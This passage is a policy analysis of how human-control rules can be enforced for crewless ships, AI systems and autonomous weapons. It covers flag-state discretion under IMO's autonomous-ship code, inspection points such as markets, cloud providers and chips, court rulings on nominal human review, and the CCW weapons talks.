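Flag states also have discretion over much of the Code's content. Depending on how the ship will operate, they can agree to waive chapters in the part with the detailed rules on overrides and voyage plans. This waiver does not cover the general duty to have a human master, but the Code is voluntary for now. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the steps towards a mandatory version.

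| Date | Step | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopts the Code | No |
| 1 July 2026 | The Code takes effect | No |
| December 2026 | The committee starts designing an "experience-building phase" to collect evidence from use | No |
| 2028 | Work on the mandatory code begins | No |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the mandatory code | Not yet |
| 1 January 2032 | Expected entry into force through SOLAS | Yes |

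These dates may slip. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept 2030 as its target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit that date.

In the meantime, crewless ships must still comply with SOLAS and the collision regulations, and UNCLOS still requires the flag state to put each ship in the charge of a qualified master. But SOLAS lets flag states grant exemptions and accept equivalent arrangements, which gives them considerable room to decide what replaces the crew.

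### One ship, four countries

Suppose a container ship with nobody aboard flies the flag of country A. Its master works in a remote centre in country B, and a company in country C owns and manages the ship, which is approaching a port in country D. Fog has reduced visibility below the ship's approved limit, but the ship has not slowed down. D's traffic controllers want a person to take control.

#### Who can order a person to take over

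The master in B already has a duty to act, and D's controllers can radio the centre through the ship. The difficulty starts if the master refuses or nobody answers.

Country A has jurisdiction over the ship and its master under UNCLOS, so it can give the order, but it cannot send officials into the remote centre in Country B to enforce the order without B's consent. IMO's legal committee recognised in 2024 that the two states would need an arrangement between them. In IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024), one delegation pointed out that a remote centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory. The group saw no need to take the concern further, and the adopted Code does not require an arrangement between the two states. Country A could withdraw the centre's certificate without B's help, but doing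 so would not slow the ship within the next ten minutes.

Country B's police can enter the centre, but the Code gives B no role in supervising it, so B may have no official who knows what to order. B could pass its own law to license remote centres. Country C can put pressure on the owner, who can instruct the master, but the Code tells companies to preserve the master's overriding authority.

Country D's powers depend on where the ship is going. It can refuse a ship entry to its port, or make entry conditional on a tug, a pilot or proof that a person has taken control. If the ship is only passing along the coast, UNCLOS prevents D from imposing its own rules on a foreign ship's design, crewing or equipment unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international rules. A voluntary code probably does not count as a generally accepted rule. Neves da Luz reaches a similar view about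 the flag state's duties, which refer to generally accepted rules in similar terms.

*Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping* suggests moving away from the genuine link and towards making the remote centre on shore the connecting factor. That would give B clear authority over the people who can stop the ship. It would also let owners shop for a lenient host country instead of a lenient flag, although moving trained staff and equipment costs more than changing a register entry.

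#### Who licenses the remote master

The flag state decides who may command the ship, wherever that person works. Under the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) code for autonomous ships, remote operators should be at least as qualified as the STCW convention on seafarers' training requires, and should have extra training in remote work. There is no international licence for remote masters yet. The IMO plans to issue guidance during the code's experience-building phase and binding standards later.

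Some countries have started without it. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *RO Certification Framework* sets out how remote operators can get a British certificate. Country A could accept a certificate like this or approve its own shorter course.

The rules on working hours are less clear. The Code calls for enough rest, but a draft submission published by the Council of the EU records an agreement at IMO that remote operators' labour and social issues are the ILO's responsibility. Until the ILO acts, the master's hours probably depend mostly on employment law in B.

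#### What inspectors in D can check

D's inspectors can board the ship and examine its hull, engines, sensors and fire equipment. They can also read its certificate and the attached record, which lists the approved centres, the operating limits and the division of tasks between people and software. They cannot watch a crew do a drill or ask the officer on watch how much sleep they have had.

Most of the evidence of human control is in B. The Code requires the ship's systems to log remote operations and automated decisions, but it guarantees access only to the flag state and marine accident investigators, not to port inspectors. It also requires the records to be kept for only 30 days, so those from the start of a long voyage may be gone when the ship arrives. China had raised the question of inspectors' access in the IMO working group, which passed it to the Maritime Safety Committee.

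D can fill part of this gap by setting conditions for entry. It could require the centre to share its logs and show, while an inspector is on board, that the master can override the navigation system. Inspecting the centre itself would need B's cooperation or the operator's consent. The marine contractors' association IMCA already publishes a checklist for such visits, *USV remote operation centre inspection* (2025), which covers crew qualifications, safety management and cyber-security. Once the Code is mandatory, D could also enforce it against ships from states outside the treaty, under the rule of no more favourable treatment.

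### Trials and commercial ships so far

Few ships operate without a crew, and most projects have stayed close to their home countries. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* began commercial service in 2022 on a short coastal route in Norway, with a crew aboard while its owner tested the autonomous systems. Japan told the IMO committee that the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project used four vessels and two remote centres. Russia reported to the same meeting on autonomous ships under its own flag.

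Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency sets out terms for small remotely operated vessels in *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*. Operators need the certificates that the workboat code prescribes for their role, and only one person may be master at a time. The vessel must meet the code's minimum staffing throughout the voyage.

In the United States, local officials judge each crewless or remote-controlled operation. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations*, issued in June 2026, guides port captains and inspection officers in these evaluations. It replaced a policy on human-supervised testing, and its legal references include the federal minimum for licensed officers.

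There is no well-documented case of an operator choosing a flag because it was lenient about autonomy, but this is weak evidence that nobody will. A ship on a domestic route needs permission from the country it operates in whatever flag it flies, so it would gain little from a foreign flag. Several of these projects also depend on national funding or test areas. Flag shopping becomes worthwhile when crewless ships start crossing oceans.

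The large open registries are already helping to write the rules. Liberia and its co-sponsors proposed to the IMO working group that networks used to control autonomous ships have dedicated channels or priority over other commercial data. A registry like Liberia's has a reputation to protect, but it also benefits from standards that its customers can meet cheaply.

### Careful experiment or competition in leniency

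Supporters of flag approval can point out that nobody yet knows how many ships one person can safely supervise. A binding limit chosen in 2026 might be far too strict or too loose. Under the Code, a flag state can start with one ship in a small area, examine the results and extend the approval. The news site gCaptain describes the earlier system as "experimental approvals and individual flag-state arrangements", so even a voluntary code gives states a common basis for comparing their decisions.

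The opposing argument is that the Code leaves the most expensive question, staffing, to the state that earns fees from the ship. In a hypothetical example, staffing one post around the clock takes five masters, at 120,000 dollars each a year. The annual cost per ship is 300,000 dollars under a flag state that allows two ships per master on duty, and 60,000 dollars under one that allows ten. Switching to the second flag saves the owner 240,000 dollars a year on each ship, while the change itself costs several thousand dollars.

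The saving from sharing one master among several ships comes with a loss of control. Suppose each ship needs the master's full attention 10% of the time, at unpredictable moments. When one ship needs help, the chance that another needs it too is 10% if the master has two ships and 61% if the master has ten. Both arrangements satisfy a rule that every ship must have a human master.

The Code contains a partial check. If a centre operates several ships, every flag state that has issued a staffing document for one of them must approve the centre's overall staffing plan. A strict flag state could therefore reject a plan that makes each master responsible for too many ships. An owner can avoid this check by using a centre that serves only ships with lenient flags.

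The case for careful experiment is stronger for ships operating today, because the same country usually controls both the flag and the waters. On international voyages before 2032, an owner could choose the most permissive flag and coastal states would have little power over a passing ship, so the case is weaker. Early leniency could also outlast the voluntary period because, as Neves da Luz notes, practice under the Code may shape what authorities and industry consider reasonable while IMO drafts the binding version.

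The experience-building phase could show whether flag states are tightening or loosening human-control rules, if they report the right data. Neves da Luz argues that near misses and failed attempts to intervene may reveal more than voyages completed without an accident. Flag states should also report how many ships each master supervises, since that figure would reveal a race to the bottom before any collision did. The IMO committee has asked for a standard reporting form, but some delegations want to limit the reporting burden.

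## Choosing where to inspect AI systems, and what to check

Port inspections work because a cargo ship must enter a port to earn money, and the state that controls the port is willing to inspect the ship. An AI system can serve customers abroad without passing through any such place, so a regulator has to find another point that the system must pass to be useful and that a willing state controls. The candidates are the market where somebody sells or uses the system, cloud providers, advanced chips, app stores and payment services, public procurement, and insurance. To enforce a human-control rule, inspectors must also be able to learn something about the people who are supposed to be in control, and they can learn very little at most of these points.

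### Sale or use in a market

A market is the closest equivalent to a port, because the state that governs it can make access conditional on human control wherever the company is registered. Under the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, inspect without notice, and order a company to correct or withdraw a system. Yew and colleagues point out that non-EU providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the Union, which gives the authority someone to contact. The deployer, the people it assigns to oversee the system, and their logs are often in the market too.

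AI systems are harder for inspectors to find than ships. Anyone in Rotterdam can see a bulk carrier arrive, but few people outside a personnel department know which software ranks its applicants. Authorities therefore depend heavily on complaints and tips.

Large fines compensate for some of this. A breach of the oversight duties can cost up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (The 7% maximum that Yew and colleagues cite applies to banned practices.) They also cite an estimate that compliance can cost up to 400,000 euros for some systems. A company with a turnover of 1 billion euros would risk a fine of up to 30 million to save 400,000, so ignoring the duties would pay only if the chance of a maximum fine were below about 1.3%. If an authority rarely inspects, the chance could easily be that low. The estimate also probably leaves out years of reviewers' wages,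 which would raise the threshold.

### Cloud providers

Many AI developers rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these providers as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as governments use banks to detect money laundering. The providers would protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

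Cloud providers already collect much of the necessary data to bill customers. The number of operations the chips perform, together with power use and network traffic, can indicate whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. But a provider cannot tell which data the customer used without inspecting the customer's code or data, which it normally may not do. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest. Such a proof might confirm that a program includes an approval step, but not that the person who clicked "approve" had read the file.

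Developers could also avoid checks by splitting their work among several providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult for training. If the reporting threshold is slightly above the largest current models and the next generation needs ten times as much computing power, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Splitting is much easier once a model is finished, which is when most human-control rules apply, because each request is separate and a company can divide them among providers.

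Heim and colleagues mainly warn that if one country imposes checks alone, customers and cloud providers may move to countries with fewer checks, since people can use a data centre from anywhere. Some governments might promote light oversight to attract investment, just as Ireland used low corporate tax to do. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering.

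The American legal basis has changed since they wrote. Their case study was Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report very large training runs and led to proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the main American checks on cloud customers now come from export controls on chips.

### Advanced chips

American companies design most advanced AI chips, so the United States can require export licences even for chips made elsewhere. A November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends this power to remote use. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is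 in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese company cannot escape the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The licence requirement still applies after a sale, as a port ban on a ship does. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that later takes on such a customer needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get one. The Bureau may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

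The rule protects national security, and its threshold is far too high for most human-control rules. It applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined computing power. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A server with eight H100s, about 1% of the threshold, could run a capable hiring tool.

Smuggling is also common. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is another chance to divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) lists purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia among the likely routes.

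Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check. One of the researchers said in Tavenner's interview that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all their criteria. In a ping-based check, a trusted server contacts the chip and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed up the signal. An inspector can use this check to learn where the chip is, but not what it is doing or who supervises it.

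Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make chip location checks compulsory. It was still being negotiated in mid-November as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act allows "periodic" audits, which need not be random, so a company could move smuggled chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound and applies equally to inspections of human oversight, because a company that knows the inspection date can bring in extra reviewers for the day.

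### App stores, payments, public buyers and insurers

Apple and Google can remove an app from most phones in a country, but they know little about how the service behind it makes decisions. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to both companies as unlawful content because it sent users' data to China. The companies then had to decide whether to remove it. A provider can often avoid app stores by offering its service through a website, and business software seldom depends on them.

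Payment companies can cut off a service's income. A 2006 American law requires them to block payments to illegal gambling sites, which is a useful precedent for AI services sold to consumers. Blocking payments would work less well when a company licenses a tool from a foreign supplier and pays by ordinary invoice.

Public buyers can see much more, because they can use contracts to require inspections, set staffing levels and get access to logs. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House told federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI and to train the people who operate it. Contract conditions affect only vendors that want government business, though large vendors often do.

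Insurers helped to discipline ordinary shipowners, and they could ask an AI company how many people it employs to oversee its systems before covering it. But few laws require insurance for AI outside vehicles, so a company can go without it. Insurers can also avoid the risk without inspecting anything, because standard American policy forms have let them exclude harm from generative AI since January 2026.

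| Inspection point | Who controls it | What it reveals about human control | How a company gets around it | Legal basis today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or use in a market | The state where the sale or use takes place | Much, if the overseers or their logs are there | Leaves the market or hides the use | GDPR now; AI Act oversight duties from December 2027 |
| Cloud providers | A few large companies and the states that regulate them | Almost nothing | Splits the work, moves it or buys its own hardware | American export rules; no human-control duty |
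| Advanced chips | Mainly the United States and its allies | Nothing | Smuggles chips or uses too few to matter | American export rules |
| App stores and payment services | Apple, Google, banks and card networks | Nothing directly | Uses a website or direct invoices | Rules on unlawful content and payments; nothing specific to oversight |
| Public procurement | Government buyers | Whatever the contract lets them inspect | Sells only to private customers | Purchasing rules and contracts |
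| Insurance | Insurers | Whatever they ask before giving cover | Goes without, where the law allows | Compulsory for vehicles, rarely for other AI |

A drafter should therefore tie a human-control rule to the market and use the other points mainly to find systems or to pressure companies that ignore an order.

### What courts count as human control

Once inspectors reach a company, they have to distinguish real from nominal human control. Two court decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, help them do this.

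In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would get no explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and SCHUFA would have no duty to.

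The judgment weakens the human-wrapper argument, which relies on a company putting a person between the machine's output and the final decision. The judgment concerns the GDPR and does not settle what counts as output under the AI Act, but an authority could use the same reasoning. The Court did not say how strongly the decision must depend on the score. An inspector could start by measuring how often the bank departs from it.

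In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for possible fraud, and Uber said a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court looked more closely at the reviewers. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them.

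Uber lost because it could not prove that its reviewers had real influence. Those drafting rules can likewise require a company to show that its oversight works, since an outsider would find it very hard to show that a reviewer had not thought about a case.

### Do overseers catch errors?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that such proof will often be available. In 2022 Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. Green also argued that the policies give faulty algorithms an appearance of safety and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the person overseeing the algorithm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence, before using it, that the proposed oversight works.

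Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions, and reported in 2025 that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In a University of Washington study published the same year, 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time. Neither experiment involved real applicants, and people might take more care when somebody's job is at stake, or less care after months of the same work.

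Usage data suggest that people rely less on approving each of an AI agent's actions as they gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many had apparently moved from approving each step (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). The figures don't measure whether they interrupted at the right moments.

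Overseers may also lose the skills they need. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

But human review can work well. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted breast scans by risk, and radiologists spent more of their time on the riskiest ones. They had 44% less reading than under the usual method and found more cancers. Final results in January 2026 showed about 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings, though the trial was designed only to show that the new method was no worse. The radiologists were specialists, and they made fewer rushed decisions. Green's demand for evidence in advance seems reasonable,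 because some arrangements would meet it.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector can start by calculating whether human reviewers have enough time for each decision. If a company employs one reviewer to approve 2,000 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has at most 14.4 seconds for each. That is enough to glance at a name and a score, but not to read a job application. If a proper reading takes three minutes, one person can handle 160 cases a day, and the company needs 13 reviewers.

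The average can be misleading, though. A reviewer might spend two seconds on each of 1,900 easy cases and still have about four minutes for each of the other 100. This resembles the Swedish method and may be sensible if the software sorts the cases reliably. The inspector should ask how long reviewers spend on different kinds of case, and check a sample of the supposedly easy ones.

The share of recommendations that the reviewer overturns is also informative but easy to misread. Suppose the reviewer overturns four of the 2,000. If 100 were wrong, at least 96 mistakes got through. If only four were wrong, the reviewer may have caught them all. The inspector usually doesn't know how many were wrong, so the overturn rate alone can't show how well the reviewer catches mistakes.

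A better test is to plant errors. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice. An inspector could add 50 fictitious applications with plainly wrong recommendations to a reviewer's queue. If the reviewer catches 10, the estimated detection rate is 20%, and given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 11% and 33%. A detection rate that low would be poor regardless of how many reviewers the company employs.

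The law should not set a minimum overturn rate. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who reverses 200 of 2,000 decisions at random to meet it will correct about 10 mistakes and wrongly reverse about 190 sound decisions.

| What to check | Evidence to ask for | How a company could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop the system | The overseer on duty stops it while the inspector watches | A manager quietly discourages anyone from using the button |
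| Time available per decision | Times at which the reviewer opened and closed each file | Reviewers leave files open without reading them |
| Share overturned | Recommendations beside final decisions, and results of planted errors | Reviewers reverse some decisions at random |
| Staffing | Rotas and caseloads for ordinary days, checked without notice | Additional staff on inspection days |
| Training | A test on sample cases, some without the system's advice | Certificates from a short course |
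| Logs | Original records of alerts, actions and the person responsible | Selective or edited records |

When a system acts by itself with a person on the loop, the inspector should check whether that person has time to intervene between an alert and the harm it warns of. If a warehouse robot can hit somebody two seconds after an alert and the overseer needs five seconds to find the right screen, the stop button won't prevent the injury. The inspector should also confirm that the button stops every running copy of the system.

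### Models that arrive without a provider

The port analogy is weakest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical weights that make them work. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and use it however they like. The developer may have no office, customers or income in a country where people use the model, and may not know that they use it.

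Two American congressional committees investigated this kind of use and reported in November 2026. The committee chairmen warn in their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that a company can download a Chinese model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least 5,000 dollars to run. Both companies said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so a regulator who looked for contracts or payments would not have found this use.

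The committees were mainly worried about security and dependence on China, and the chairmen want American companies to build competing models, but the evidence is still useful for enforcing human-control rules. Airbnb and DoorDash are large, well-known companies, and Airbnb runs its versions of the models on servers in the United States. An inspector can easily find these deployers, even though no provider entered the United States.

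The EU AI Act would often treat the deployer as the provider too. A company that builds a hiring tool from a downloaded model and puts it into service under its own name must meet both the design duties in Article 14 and the staffing duty in Article 26. Inspectors can check the people who oversee the tool as easily as if the company had paid for the model.

Open weights undermine safeguards inside the model. The committees' foreword states that users can strip the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If a developer trained a model to request a person's approval before taking risky actions, a user could probably remove that behavior too. A human-control rule should therefore require approval steps and stop buttons in the surrounding system, where the deployer is responsible for them and an inspector can test them.

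*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees also recommended an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components in a product. This list would help an authority find every product that contains a faulty model. Removing the model could still take time, since DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one that was built into a larger system. In the meantime, an authority that finds poor oversight could order the company to add reviewers or suspend the function.

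China may restrict future releases, but Webster thinks its government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Restrictions would not recall copies people have already downloaded. The hardest case is therefore a small, anonymous operator with a downloaded model and a rented server. Such an operator resembles the shadow fleet more than Airbnb does.

### Systems used inside the developer, and services from abroad

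Developers may use some of the most capable systems only for their own research and programming, which leaves no sale to inspect and no outside customers to complain. The AI Act can cover a system that a company builds for itself, but writing software is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the oversight duties generally would not apply.

Cloud records are less reliable here too. A developer may own its data centres or have close financial ties to the company that does, and Heim and colleagues warn that this gives developer and provider unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers, and would not let a company escape the rules by calling its computing "internal". California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, included some similar measures. It required large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic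 risk from internal use, and it protected employees who report serious dangers. An inspector could also enter the data centre or office, but only where a state has jurisdiction and a law that allows entry.

Authorities can see a service sold in their market from abroad, but they may not be able to see the people who oversee it. Dutch judges could rule on Uber's reviewers in Kraków because Uber's European business is based in Amsterdam and had to defend itself there. If a company has no European base, an authority could require it to share logs in exchange for access to the market. The authority could also buy the service without identifying itself and submit test cases with known answers. This would measure how often the machine and its reviewers together make mistakes, though it could not show which of them is responsible. Visiting the reviewers would require the company's consent or help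 from the country where they work. Data centres in orbit, or on foreign soil under another state's law, would make physical visits even harder.

### Why large providers are easier to reach

These gaps matter less for the largest providers, which need revenue from a few rich markets to pay for their models. OpenAI's quick return to Italy in 2023 is an example. A market order can also have a wider effect than a port detention, because it can stop an AI service for every customer in the country, while detaining a ship leaves the rest of the owner's fleet at sea.

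The hardware behind these services is also hard to hide. The most capable models need data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips and use large amounts of land, power and cooling. Heim and colleagues point out that far fewer companies can provide computing on this scale than can run a bank, so regulators would have relatively few to supervise. A company can reincorporate elsewhere in days, but building a replacement data centre normally takes much longer.

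Governments would still have to use this power to support human-control rules. The United States now uses its influence over chips mainly to limit China's access to computing. Heim and colleagues suggest that it and its allies could instead sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt common oversight standards. They acknowledge that this could hurt American chipmakers and would work only while the allies kept their technical lead. Even then, sellers could check compliance only at large data centres. The hiring tool runs on an eight-chip server, so authorities would still have to find it through the employer that uses it.

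## When states seek the escape or offer it to others

Port inspectors and market authorities can enforce a human-control rule only if their own government wants it obeyed. Sometimes a government wants to use a system that such a rule would forbid, most clearly an autonomous weapon. The EU AI Act excludes military systems, so a common rule for them would have to come from a treaty. A government may also help others avoid the rule by letting foreign companies or states operate on its soil under different law.

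### What the weapons talks proposed on human control

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) drafted possible contents for a new agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of that December, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in, even if the operator chose the kind of target beforehand.

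The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under it, states should limit what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement. Someone should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

These measures are looser than a requirement to keep a person in or on the loop. Suppose an army launches a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for radar vehicles and destroys itself after 40 minutes if it finds none. Nobody approves the strike or can call the drone back, but the launch could satisfy the draft because people set the limits in advance. A drafter who wants somebody to watch the flight would have to add that requirement.

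The draft requires states to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction", which is broad enough that registering a drone elsewhere would not avoid the rules. The mine and cluster-munition treaties use the phrase "jurisdiction or control", which more clearly includes places a state holds without lawful title, such as occupied land.

The version the experts adopted in early September 2026 was weaker. It still affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, the final text dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covered only international humanitarian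 law (the law of armed conflict) instead of international law as a whole. The International Committee of the Red Cross had supported the requirements on predictability and traceability, arguing in its August working paper that they helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice (ICRC, 2026).

### Which states resisted, and what they decided in November

At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). A flag state has similar freedom to decide how large a ship's crew must be. If a treaty gave states this freedom over weapons, a government could keep almost any system without leaving the treaty.

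Turkey said the text's references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. The United States praised the paragraphs on human judgement but wanted more time to work out how existing law applies. India warned against stigmatising new technology. Russia also argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Existing law applies to these weapons but does not specify how much supervision is enough, which is the main thing a human-control rule would add.

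Most states wanted to go further. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported that on 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to move to negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 70 members of the weapons convention, a majority, ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

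The members met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol (an additional treaty under the convention). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also attributes the weak result to Russia's opposition.

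The experts will therefore work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, and it does commit opponents to drafting a text. But the convention's last two weapons protocols entered into force two and a half to three years after adoption. At that pace, a binding protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would not take effect until 2031.

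### A state's lawful ways out

A company has to change something about its business to escape a rule, but a state can often decline to accept the rule. States have done this with the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, which bans most weapons that scatter small bombs. The table compares these treaties with a possible new protocol on autonomous weapons.

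| Way out | Mine and cluster-munition treaties | A protocol to the weapons convention |
|---|---|---|
| Not joining | Open to any state | Open even to the convention's members, which accept each protocol separately |
| Reservation, by which a state excludes part of a treaty for itself | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the protocol forbids it or the reservation defeats its purpose |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice, but no exit during an armed conflict | One year's notice, with a similar wartime limit |
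| Testing on another state's territory | Forbidden, because members may not develop or use the weapons anywhere | Depends on whether the protocol covers development |
| Operations with a non-member ally | Expressly allowed under the cluster-munition treaty, disputed under the mine treaty | Depends on the text |

States have used most of these routes to avoid other weapons rules, but none has used them to avoid a treaty rule on human control of weapons, because no such rule exists yet. When the United States joined the convention's protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, it reserved the right to use them against military targets among civilians if it judged that doing so would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. Several European governments objected, but the reservation remained.

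Testing abroad is harder to classify. A treaty normally binds a state's own forces wherever they act, so an army could not escape a ban on development by using a foreign test range. A private manufacturer might be able to, if it ran the tests through a subsidiary in a non-member state. In 2025 Ukraine began inviting foreign companies to test their weapons at the front. Companies had good reason to accept regardless of any rules, because a test range cannot reproduce Russian jamming. If a future protocol left out development, as the September text does, it would not cover these tests anyway.

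### What happened to the bans on mines and cluster munitions

Governments negotiated both treaties outside the weapons convention, partly because its consensus rule had produced weak results or none. This let them agree on complete bans, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now face the same choice. According to the United Nations transcript, South Africa and South Korea, among others, argued in September for staying in the convention to keep the major military powers involved. Their argument is serious, but those powers could still decline to join a protocol they had helped to write.

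For about 25 years no state left the Mine Ban Treaty. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster-munition treaty, in March 2025. All five countries border Russia, which had used mines heavily in Ukraine, and they said they needed the same means of defence. They gave the required six months' notice. Ukraine could not withdraw because it was at war, so it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Several members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

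These governments left because they feared an armed neighbour outside the treaty, and cost had little to do with it. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face similar pressure if Russia stayed out. They could also deploy the banned weapons sooner after leaving. A country that leaves the Mine Ban Treaty has to make or buy mines, which takes time and is hard to hide. An army with remotely controlled drones might need only a software update, which it could prepare during the notice period.

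Article 21 of the cluster-munition treaty lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Members must not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is exclusively theirs. Canada's 2014 law comes close to this limit by letting a Canadian commander in a joint operation authorise activities that may involve an ally's use of cluster munitions. Cooperation has reportedly gone as far as letting American cluster munitions cross Germany, a treaty member, on their way to Ukraine.

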